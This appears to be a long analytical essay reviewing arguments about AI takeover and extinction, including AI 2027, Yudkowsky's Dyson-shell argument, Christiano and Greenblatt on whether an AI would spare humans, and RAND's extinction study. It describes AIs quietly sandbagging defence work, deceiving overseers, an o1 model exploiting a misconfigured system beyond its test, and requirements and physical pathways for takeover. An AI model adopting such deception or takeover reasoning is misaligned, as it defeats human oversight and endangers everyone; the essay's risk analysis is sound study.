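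Part of this is unfair to *AI 2027*, in which the AI takes two years, starts with existing factories and employs large numbers of people. But Kaveh is right about the hauling. A solar farm weighs very roughly 10 kilograms per square metre of land, including the steel that holds up the panels. Tiling the Great Plains of North America, about 3 million square kilometres, would take some 30 billion tonnes of material. Moving that in three months would mean carrying about ten times as much as the world's ships do. Panels a tenth as heavy would reduce the load to what ships carry now, and local factories could make some of the parts from nearby sand and ore, but those factories would also take time to build. Covering the ice caps would be harder still, and the panels there would spend months of each year in darkness.

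The hacker and entrepreneur George Hotz, whose company makes driver-assistance hardware, raised similar objections to the same authors' next scenario. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (Hotz, writing as geohot, 2026) mocks the scenario's ocean data centre and asks whether anyone considered the barnacles. He writes that suppliers send the wrong part, devices fail after twenty minutes, a chip takes three months to make, and cheap shipping by boat from China takes three weeks, however clever the customer is.

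Delays like these limit how quickly an economy can correct a mistake or test a new design, but not how much it can eventually produce, since a thousand boats can be at sea at once. If an AI needs ten versions of a chip and has to see each one working before it designs the next, it will wait two and a half years however fast it thinks. It could save some of that time with accurate simulations or by testing many designs in parallel.

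Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, applies the argument to AI research. According to InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report of a podcast interview, he thinks laboratories are shorter of computer chips than of scientists. He estimates that they use chips for new discoveries at about 35% of the ideal efficiency. Automated researchers might raise that to 90%, which would give one large jump and then leave the laboratories short of hardware again. He adds that even an AI able to design a Dyson sphere would need bulldozers before it could build a bulldozer factory.

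The bulldozer example isn't a problem for *AI 2027*, because the world already has bulldozers and the AI can buy them. McGrew's point about chips is more serious. Going from 35% to 90% is a 2.6-fold improvement, and if research sped up by the same factor, the scenario's route to superintelligence in 2027 would stall early. METR's estimate that progress has roughly doubled is compatible with McGrew's view. A speed-up well beyond 2.6-fold, with no matching increase in chips, would be evidence against his view.

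To check such claims without predicting exactly what a superintelligence would do, Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology and asking how long a billion AIs, each as good as the best human experts, would need to build it. If they could build it in a few years, smarter AIs could too. If they couldn't, people can then discuss which extra abilities would make it possible. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky reasoned this way in 1903 when he calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first reached space.

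### Buterin and the defenders

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the scenario's dates for the sake of argument but disputes its last step. In his view, *AI 2027* gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. Yet *AI 2027* also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in the same period.

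He estimates that cleaner air, instant warnings to infected people and stronger immune systems could together cut the spread of airborne disease ten- to twentyfold. Constant monitoring would make it hard for an attacker to infect the world unnoticed. He doesn't expect people to come through an AI attack unharmed, but a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and so has a lot to lose.

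Buterin names three conditions for this to work. Local authorities, or AIs that Consensus-1 doesn't control, must run physical security. Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them. And it must not dominate the world's information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He thinks the first condition may or may not be met. He is more hopeful about the other two, because AI can also help programmers remove bugs before release and can warn people when someone is manipulating them.

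Kokotajlo (2025) posted the essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and answered it in the comments. His main reply was that the race ending contains no friendly second-strongest AI. Nobody in it learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the most capable systems have all joined the same coalition. The AI researcher Abram Demski made the same point about the defences, arguing that people would ask these AIs to design the filters and sensors, and that the AIs could fail to deliver them or supply versions that didn't work.

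Davidson doubted that the AIs could get away with holding back on defence work. OpenBrain's employees don't want to die, so they could ask an AI for the fifty most promising defences and have human experts write their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, the employees would have reason to suspect it and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that many people want OpenAI to adopt reforms that stop it from gaining too much power. OpenAI hasn't adopted most of them, but critics can't build a consensus that this proves bad intent. He expects suspicious employees to have the same difficulty with an AI that funds many impressive defence projects and neglects the few that matter.

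This is a good answer if managers trust the AI, as they do in the story. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, pointed out that a company united in demanding defences would have far more influence over its AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded the point for that case.

They also disagreed about how much a lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that defenders six months behind the leading AI would lose. Davidson replied that six months matters little if it takes years to build the physical infrastructure for either a takeover or a defence. A six-month lead makes the leader's industry about 1.4 times as large as the defenders' if both double every year, but 64 times as large if both double every month. Critics who think that factories grow slowly therefore also have a reason to be more optimistic about defence, although a leader could still win by finding a strategy nobody else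 had considered.

Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that people would build defences in time even if they could. He asked why nobody had made an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably ally against people and split the gains. A commenter, GideonF, suggested that one of the superintelligences might prefer to side with humanity in return for most of the universe's resources. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, objected that people could never enforce such a deal.

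Kokotajlo conceded that he expects real events to be messier than the scenario, perhaps more like a war, and said that he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the story short and simple. He also agreed that defenders would have more room to act if AI progressed more slowly. But he challenged Buterin to write his own version, showing who would build the defences, when, and how they would stop AIs that political leaders already trusted.

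Buterin's defences would also do little to protect land. In the story, Consensus-1 gets permission to build from governments it has captured, so people could lose their fields even if their air filters worked perfectly. Survivors of a failed attack would know what they were facing, but they would struggle to fight back if the machines already grew their food and ran their power stations.

### Whether a slower build-out removes the danger

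The arguments against fast growth cast more doubt on Consensus-1's motive for killing people than on the extinction that ends the scenario. If filling the prairies takes thirty years, Consensus-1 would not be short of land in 2030 and would have no reason to kill people for it then. But it could survive without people long before the prairies were full, once it had enough robots to run its own power stations, mines and chip factories.

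The energy industry alone employs roughly 70 million people worldwide. About 17 million robots could work the same number of hours if they ran around the clock and were as skilled as the people they replaced. Building them at a million a month would take less than a year and a half. Mining and chipmaking would require more robots, but the AI wouldn't have to supply energy to eight billion people. An AI trying to prevent human interference, rather than to gain farmland, might act as soon as it had enough robots.

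Delay helps much less if the AI has already taken control. In AI 2027's race ending, people probably lose their last plausible chance to influence events in December 2027, before there are any special economic zones. To be certain of winning, Consensus-1 then waits longer than it needs to. Such an AI could wait for decades if construction were slow, which would give people decades more life but little chance to change the outcome.

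A slow build-out is more useful if people still have some control when it starts, because they would have longer to discover that an AI was deceiving them. Lifland thinks learning to test an AI's loyalty in 2028 may matter more than being able to build a loyal one. Buterin considers superintelligence less risky if it comes in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. But more time doesn't guarantee safety. Hotz, who rejects any sudden takeover, still thinks that machines or some kind of hybrid will probably succeed humanity in the long run.

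If its output doubled every year, the robot economy in the table would take more than ten years to cover an area equal to a tenth of the world's cropland. Satellites would show it spreading, and for much of that time people could refuse to supply the parts, ore and repairs it still needed.

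## Yudkowsky's argument that Earth would lose its sunlight

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues admit that the AI in *AI 2027* could take its materials from Mercury and the asteroids and leave Earth alone. Some people think any superintelligence would do so. Effective accelerationists, or "e/accs", who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, often argue that the solar system is so large that an AI would have no use for Earth's resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered them in September 2024 in a series of Twitter posts, which MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*.

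### The argument and its central figure

Yudkowsky's argument has five premises:

1. At least one superintelligence will keep wanting more energy, however much it already has.
2. It will be able to build a Dyson shell and catch nearly all the Sun's light.
3. Leaving a gap so that light still reaches the Earth would cost it a little energy.
4. An agent won't give up even a little for something it doesn't care about.
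5. People can't offer it anything worth the price.

If all five hold, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave the Earth in the dark. Yudkowsky wants to show here that the size of the solar system does not by itself protect anyone. He doesn't try to prove that an AI wouldn't care about people, which he calls a different and longer argument.

The cost in the third premise comes from geometry. Imagine a sphere around the Sun whose radius, d, is the distance to the Earth, about 149.6 million kilometres. All the Sun's light passes through this sphere, which has an area of 4πd². The Earth has a radius, R, of about 6,378 kilometres, so it blocks a disc with an area of πR². Its share of the light is

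πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The Sun gives off roughly 383 trillion TW, and the Earth receives about 174,000 TW of it.

A real gap would let more light through than this, because the Sun is about a hundred times as wide as the Earth. A shell at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 860,000 kilometres across for the whole Sun to shine on the whole Earth. About 14 millionths of the Sun's light would pass through it, roughly 30,000 times as much as the Earth receives. The AI could capture nearly all of the light that missed the Earth with more collectors further out.

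An AI that wanted to spare the Earth would also have to deal with heat. A shell that uses the Sun's energy eventually gives it off again as infrared, so the Earth would probably stay warm even without a gap in the shell, but crops would die because plants can't grow on infrared. With a gap, the Earth would get both sunlight and infrared. The infrared would add about 340 watts per square metre, some ninety times the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, so the AI would have to point its radiators away from the Earth. All this means that preserving the Earth would take more resources than Yudkowsky's figure suggests, but still very little compared with what an AI that controlled a star would have.

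### Asking a billionaire for $77

Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, whose fortune was about $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77.18 of that fortune. Arnault can easily afford to give that amount away, but he won't do so just because someone asks, and he won't pay $77 for a biscuit he can buy for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could likewise use the Earth's sunlight to produce more than people would ever give it in exchange, so comparative advantage would not save them.

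The comparison shows that wealth alone doesn't make anyone generous, but not that rich people refuse every small request. In 2019 Arnault's family and LVMH pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, nearly three million times as much as $77. Arnault also has a reason to refuse strangers that would not apply to the AI. Giving $77 to everyone in the world would cost him more than $600 billion, whereas the AI would have only one Earth to spare.

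Yudkowsky replies that, at $77 a time, Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and that there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on. If he chose among them at random, he would almost certainly never choose yours. But people are not a random cause to an AI that they built and trained on their own writing. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could spend the $77 if he wanted to, and says that this "if" matters much more than the size of his fortune. The fourth premise is therefore sound, but it does not establish whether the AI would care.

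### Whether an AI would want all the sunlight

Yudkowsky's simplest reason for the first premise is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. AI companies say they want to cure cancer and ageing, and Yudkowsky thinks only a very persistent AI could do that.

His example is OpenAI's o1 model. In a 2024 security test, the model had to break into a server and read a secret text, but a bug stopped the server from starting. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system for the test machines, and used it to start a new copy of the server with an instruction to print the secret text.

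This shows that a model may reach its goal in a way nobody planned, but o1's goal had an end, and o1 did not go on to collect other secrets or look for more computers. Some programs don't hurry towards their goal. The makers of HexHex, which plays the board game Hex, found it hard to train the program to finish a won game quickly, because they rewarded it only for winning.

Yudkowsky also gives more technical reasons. Training might leave an AI with a hundred different goals, and he thinks at least one would probably be open-ended. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working one to serve it, since that could be the easiest way to get things done. Even if most AIs were easygoing, one ambitious AI could be enough to take Earth's sunlight, although the others would have a reason to stop it because they would lose their sunlight too.

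The second premise is hard to check because, according to Epoch AI, few people have studied how difficult it would be to build a Dyson shell. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did study it in *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), and estimated that machines could take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors in about three decades.

### Heating the oceans

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describe an earlier danger in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's story, an AI called Sable escapes and eventually develops fusion reactors and tiny molecular machines. According to *Book review*, a summary on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, fusion plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people but not for factories, and the oceans boil away as they are used for coolant. Sable doesn't need to attack anyone at this stage. Soares told the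 podcast Clearer Thinking that when an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025), written separately from the book, gives a timescale for this kind of disaster. It warns that if an AI thinks at superhuman speed and its machines copy themselves, "the Earth could easily become uninhabitable within a few months" because of heat and waste from huge engineering projects.

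The table compares this with the 1,900 TW of waste heat that would warm the planet as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. It leaves out the heat that would escape into space in the meantime, so its last two figures are slightly low.

| Effect | Heat released | Doublings from 55 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual warming of about 3°C | 1,900 TW | 15 |
| Top 75 metres of the ocean 30°C warmer in three months | about 400,000 TW | 23 |
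| Oceans boiled dry in a year | about 120 million TW | 31 |

There is enough fuel for any of these, since the heavy hydrogen in a litre of seawater could release some 4,000 times the energy needed to boil that litre away. The constraint is the number of reactors. Releasing 400,000 TW would take about 130 million plants, each producing as much heat as a large nuclear reactor does now, and the world has around 440 such reactors.

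MIRI's "few months" therefore depends on how fast the machines multiply. They would have to double their output every four days to go from today's data centres to 400,000 TW in three months. If output doubled every month, the whole build-out would take nearly two years, but the last stretch, from 1,900 TW, when the climate had hardly begun to respond, to a lethally hot planet, would take less than eight months. With yearly doublings, that stretch would take almost eight years.

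Heat would eventually limit the machines as well. A planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate an extra 400,000 TW the Earth's surface would have to reach more than 90°C. Today's chips fail at around 100°C. To get much more energy than this, an AI would do better to build in space, since 400,000 TW is only about a billionth of the Sun's output. People would die before then, at much lower temperatures than the chips could tolerate.

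### Whether slight care would be enough

Soares (2023) explains in *But why would the AI kill us?* why he expects an indifferent AI to kill everyone. He argues that being able to mine asteroids wouldn't make it spare people, because it could take the asteroids as well as the Sun's light and the energy stored in plants and animals. He also argues that it would have a reason to get rid of people, because they might build a rival AI.

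Paul Christiano replied in the comments that Soares should talk about quantities. He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. Burning every living thing on Earth, for example, would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a twenty-thousandth of a second. The larger drawback of sparing people would be delay, since the AI would have to build more slowly to keep the planet livable. Christiano thought the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

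A month's delay would matter very little to an AI that plans to settle other galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, a spacecraft that left today could never reach anything now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. That limit shrinks by about one light year every year, so a month's delay would reduce the volume of space the AI could ever reach by about one part in 66 billion.

Christiano argued that sparing humanity would take so few resources that even a very weak preference for or against human survival would decide the matter. People spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, about $100 a year, on protecting the environment and on respecting gods that most of them don't believe in. He thought there were many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. Carl Shulman agreed, and said the AI could prevent people from building a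 rival without killing them. Several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with the person's food.

Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected it to replace real people with a version it liked better, which he counts as killing them. He and Yudkowsky make a similar case in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement. They imagine an AI that cares a little about "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms. These are examples rather than predictions, and their best guess is that an AI would not care about people even this much.

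These examples do more to show that people could lose their future than that they would all die, since people survive in several of them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes one such outcome. Most people wouldn't want a civilisation of intelligent octopuses to die out if they could save it easily and safely. An AI that felt the same about humans would let them live but might never return any power to them.

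Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put numbers on the disagreement in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumes that misaligned AI has already taken control, and thinks there is an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives three main reasons why a small motive might still fail, which together he considers about 20% likely:

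- The AI might be too impatient to accept even a short delay.
- Several AIs might be racing one another, so that none could afford to slow down.
- The AI might simply never get round to it, as people often don't with their least important plans.

Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance that industrial growth would kill everyone. People could also die in the takeover itself, or because an AI wanted them dead. With those causes included, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. The result depends heavily on the 85%, and one reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

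Greenblatt also points out that an AI could save people without saving the Earth. It might boil the oceans and keep everyone in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He thinks sparing the planet would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, while keeping people only as software might take a trillionth. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight the Earth receives. An AI that cared very little about people might choose the options that use fewer resources. Greenblatt counts scanning people against their will as killing them.

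### Trade, information and insurance

An AI that felt nothing for people might still find a use for them. Their labour is the least likely use, because an AI that can enclose the Sun can build better workers. They are more likely to be useful as a source of information, since they and the rest of life on Earth took billions of years to evolve and would be hard to recreate. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, asks it to keep its options open. An AI that plans to turn whole planets into computers will know much more later than it does now, and might regret destroying the only biosphere it had. Bringing people back could take more resources than sparing them, and the people it brought back would be less likely to trust it.

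This is a good reason to delay an irreversible decision, but a weaker reason to protect eight billion people. The AI could scan a few thousand people, store the genes of every species and keep a small nature reserve. It might lose some information, but probably not enough to matter to it.

Other powers might also give the AI a reason to spare humans. If it later met aliens, they might trade with it for any humans it had kept, or refuse to trust an AI that had killed its makers. Christiano adds that a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI could run simulations in which other AIs wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat people kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare the Earth as a precaution, since doing so would take few of its resources.

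Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain scans and sell them to aliens, but he doesn't think this is what people hope for when they ask to be left alone. The insurance argument also depends on these unknown powers caring about humans in particular. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85% objected that most kind aliens might be just as pleased with a trillion happy beings of some other sort. Nobody knows whether such aliens exist, so an AI could reasonably give the argument very little weight, or enough to justify spending a billionth of its resources.

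### The first years of expansion

Yudkowsky's calculation applies to an AI that already controls the Sun's output, but a new superintelligence's chips, factories, power stations and human workers would all be on Earth, as would the only mines it could use straight away. Sparing the Earth at that stage could mean giving up much of what it had. Christiano therefore considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth more important and more plausible than a Dyson shell.

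A patient AI with no rivals could still be careful without losing much. If its industry doubled every month and it used only half the land and energy available to it, it would fall one month behind. It could fall several months behind and still lose less than a billionth of the space it could ever reach.

Competition changes this, because a delay that would barely matter if all the AIs waited together could ruin one that waited alone. If two equal AIs doubled their industry every month and one paused for three months to protect the Earth, its rival would end up with eight times as much industry and might take everything. Christiano thought in 2023 that this kind of conflict was the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. He also suggested that an AI might care about "turning Earth in particular into a giant datacenter", in which case no amount of room elsewhere would help.

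Soares doubts that such a race would last long, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. That would remove the pressure to hurry but leave people dependent on the goals of a single system. Several AIs might also agree to slow down together, since they could all keep their relative positions and would lose very little. They would need to be able to check that none of them was cheating, and at least one would have to want the Earth to survive.

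Once the AIs had factories in space, Earth would become one of the worst places to get building material. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 17 kilowatt-hours, about 22 times as much as from the Moon and 7 times as much as from Mercury. Anyone still alive by then would have much less that the AIs needed, and the cost of leaving them some sunlight would be close to Yudkowsky's $77.

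## RAND's test of whether AI could cause extinction

Most of these scenarios explain at length why an AI or a machine economy might harm people, but say little about how it would kill everyone. In 2025 three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, led the study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, working with Emily Lathrop, an engineer, and Alvin Moon, a mathematician.

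### A hypothesis to refute

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The RAND team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a counterexample, but the collapse of society would not count as one, however many people died.

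RAND's researchers chose three threats that people commonly regard as existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each. Vermeer doubted that forecasts were much use to policymakers. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%. It is hard to say what evidence would prove any of them wrong, whereas the number of warheads in the world or the tonnage of a gas is easier to check.

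However, the test can refute the hypothesis with one sound scenario but can't confirm it with three failed ones, because an AI might use a fourth. *Conclusively* is also a high bar, since a scenario can be likely enough to worry about without being certain to work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a related point, that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

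### Nuclear war and disease

The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they could not hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would make less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that counts nuclear war as an extinction threat this century, though an unlikely one.

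The researchers could not rule out extinction through engineered disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger, so the AI would have to find and kill them another way.

### Deliberate climate change

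Climate change was the hardest of the three to dismiss. Vermeer does not think ordinary warming could cause extinction, even if AI sped it up, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The most potent traps about 24,000 times as much heat per tonne over a century. Vermeer estimates that "a few hundred megatons" of such gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave people with nowhere to live.

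This pathway is more likely to kill the last survivors than nuclear war or an epidemic. The gases spread through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so they affect even remote islands and mountain valleys. They would also cause a thousand years of heat, which is too long for anyone to wait out in a stocked shelter. Smoke from a nuclear war would clear within a decade or so, and an epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect, so a community with enough food and isolation could outlast either.

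The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's conclusion that the scenario is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". (Despite the headline, the researchers analysed scenarios on paper and did not play war games.) But the study also says "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". A government with enough chemical plants could do the same thing without AI. The hypothesis was about AI, and the scenario suggests only that humanity has a way to destroy itself, not that AI makes this much more likely.

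Vermeer's tonnage also looks low. If somebody released 300 million tonnes of the most potent gas, the Earth would retain about 7 extra watts per square metre. That is a little less than the effect of two doublings of carbon dioxide, and would eventually warm the planet by about 5°C. With 500 million tonnes, the warming would be about 9°C. Both estimates generously assume that the effect stays proportional to the amount, although each extra tonne traps less heat as a gas builds up. Either amount of warming would be a catastrophe, and the second could make much of the tropics unlivable, but people could probably survive near the poles, as Vermeer expects them to in ordinary climate change. Making the whole planet uninhabitable would probably take several times as much gas, unless the first few degrees set off much stronger warming, for example by breaking up the low clouds that shade the oceans.

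Even the lower figure, 300 million tonnes, is more than 30,000 times the roughly 9,000 tonnes of the most potent gas that the world now releases each year. To make that much in twenty years, factories would have to produce 15 million tonnes annually. The gas is about three-quarters fluorine by weight, and nearly all the fluorine that industry uses comes from a mineral called fluorspar. Making 300 million tonnes of the gas would take around 480 million tonnes of fluorspar, which is about fifty years of mining at the current rate and more than the world's known reserves. Mining companies, shippers and governments would notice demand on that scale long before all the gas had been made.

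In the RAND scenario, the AI hides the work by stockpiling the gas and releasing it all at once. Storing 300 million tonnes would take a large share of the world's oil tanker capacity, and the stockpile would leak. If only 0.1% escaped over twenty years, the leak would average 15,000 tonnes a year. Scientists have detected smaller emissions of a banned gas that destroys ozone. In 2018 they reported that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year more than expected. Within a year they had traced about half of that excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

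RAND's report concludes that nobody could cause extinction with greenhouse gases by accident. It says an AI would have to run chemical manufacturing on a huge scale, want extinction, and conceal its purpose, its actions and their effects. That reasoning makes sense while people are watching and can shut the factories, but less sense for an economy that people no longer control. Chip factories already use some of these gases and let a little escape. An AI that ran such an economy without regard for the climate, and made thousands of times as many chips, might release dangerous amounts without planning to kill anyone, and it would have no reason to hide what it was doing.

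People could respond even after a release. The oceans would delay much of the warming by decades, and governments could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. But somebody would have to keep spraying for as long as the gases lasted. If war or economic collapse interrupted the spraying, most of the postponed warming would arrive within a few years, when people were least able to cope.

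### What an AI would need

Vermeer and his colleagues list four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction by any of the three routes:

- It would have to aim at extinction.
- It would have to control the physical systems that do the damage, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing.
- It would have to keep running without human maintainers.

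They think an AI that lacked any of these would fail. The fourth is easy to overlook, but an AI that killed most people today would soon lose its electricity, with nobody left to repair the grid, and would still have to hunt down the survivors. The superintelligence in *AI 2027* avoids this problem because it has enough robots when it attacks. Vermeer thinks it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, since developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen systems scheme and deceive.

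The first item is a goal, and the other three are abilities that evaluators can test for. A laboratory can measure how well a model deceives people, and a government can track which factories and power stations AI controls and how many data centres could run for a month without a human visitor. Moon and other researchers have since worked on more general warning signs. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Dolnick Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models that ecologists use for populations and ecosystems.

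Vermeer's advice in Scientific American is mostly about the means of killing. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, better pandemic surveillance and restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases. These measures would help whether the danger came from an AI, a government or an accident. An amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer already limits hydrofluorocarbons, which are common in refrigerators, but it doesn't cover the most potent greenhouse gases.

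He also favours research on AI safety, partly because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms, but he opposes shutting AI development down. A shutdown would make sense, he writes, only if people cared little about the benefits of AI. But someone who cares a lot about the benefits may still prefer to get them later and more safely. On Growiec and Prettner's preferred assumptions, for example, even very fast growth would not justify a 1% chance of immediate extinction, and much of the range of forecasts that Vermeer mentions is above 1%.

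### An AI that takes control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), objects that RAND's team looked for extinction during an AI takeover rather than after it. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country to take it over. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it wanted. The Observatory also sees no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined.

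The Dutch example shows that an invader can gain control of a country with few deaths. Most of the Dutch also survived the occupation, but control made mass murder possible. After the surrender, the Germans and their collaborators deported and murdered about 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands, some three-quarters of the country's Jewish population. They could do so because they ran the registries, the police and the railways. An AI with similar control would no longer need to hide a chemical plant from inspectors, but it would still need a motive to kill people, and the Dutch example isn't evidence that it would have one.

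A commenter on the essay complained that the Observatory should have offered a counterexample. The complaint is reasonable, since the essay was replying to a study that included a request for one. The Observatory answered that a ruler could order part of the population to kill the rest, and that past genocides had been carried out with low technology. This explains how mass killing might start, but not how it would extend to the people who gave the orders or lived outside the ruler's control.

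The researchers also examined their three pathways separately. They acknowledge that a capable attacker might combine methods, so that no single method had to reach everyone, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But they don't analyse a combination, so their findings may understate the danger.

They judged what an AI could do mainly against obstacles that exist now. For example, an AI could not carry out the disease pathway until generally capable robots were common, which the Observatory thinks may happen soon. In the scenarios of rapid industrial growth, robots are everywhere before anybody dies, which would meet two of the four requirements (control of physical systems and independence from human maintainers). RAND has separately used role-play to study how governments would behave in such a crisis. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith,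 Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), including Vermeer, describe four runs of an exercise in which players acted as senior American security officials and recommended a response to a "Robot Insurgency".

RAND's study omits displacement, its most important omission for the dispute over land and energy. The familiar examples in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) are an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and an Earth turned into paper clip factories. RAND tested the first two. The third is a case of displacement, in which everyone dies but nobody aims at extinction, so the AI would not meet RAND's first requirement and would count as harmless under the study's test.

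A similar team could test displacement much the same way, by asking how much land, energy and time it would take. Covering the world's cropland with solar farms, or warming the planet with waste heat, is physically possible, as is making the gas. It would be harder to explain why people let the growth continue. RAND's three pathways are of little use for this because each assumes an attacker who must avoid being caught.

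### From catastrophe to extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a longer and more abstract work, also starts from Vermeer's insistence on the difference between a catastrophe and an extinction. It borrows the idea of failure-mode analysis from engineering, where people list the ways a machine can break and the barriers that should prevent each one. It doesn't follow the formal procedure, score the likelihood of each failure or estimate the chance of extinction.

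The RAND researchers distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future, and from disempowerment, in which people permanently lose their influence. Under their strict definition, even a population that can no longer have children is not yet extinct, because technology might help it.

For disasters, they trace a chain in which a hazardous AI process affects the world, the effects spread, people fail to intervene, a catastrophe follows, and people fail to survive or recover. Each step needs its own argument, because good evidence for one does not support the next. For example, a demonstration that AI can disable a power grid is little evidence about whether people could live without the grid.

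They express the last step as a probability. If p is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes once it has happened, then

chance of a permanent outcome through catastrophe = p(1 − Q).

If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of avoiding a permanent outcome afterwards (Q) is 95%, the risk of permanent loss is 0.5%. If Q were 50%, the risk would be 5%. Two people could agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe and still differ tenfold on the risk of permanent loss, because they disagree about how well people recover from disasters. The formula leaves out gradual disempowerment, which may happen without any catastrophe, so Sienicki and Sienicki add that risk separately.

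They also warn against multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome. If people had a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three, multiplying would give a 73% chance of avoiding them all. The true figure could be from 70% to 90%, depending on how often the same failures lead to all three outcomes.

The framework classifies outcomes carefully but adds no evidence about how likely they are. RAND's numbers, even those that look doubtful, are more useful for judging what could kill the last survivors. But the framework makes it easier to see what RAND left out. RAND studied only extinction, so it would count a nuclear war that left a few million people farming in the southern hemisphere as a failure for the AI. Under the broader definition, that war could still be an existential catastrophe if the survivors never recovered.

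Survivors of a famine caused by displacement would have to recover while machines were still building. An author who argues that such a famine would end in extinction has to explain why the machines would keep expanding into the last inhabited places, including those with poor sunlight and nothing worth mining.

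## Environmental harm from data centres without superintelligence

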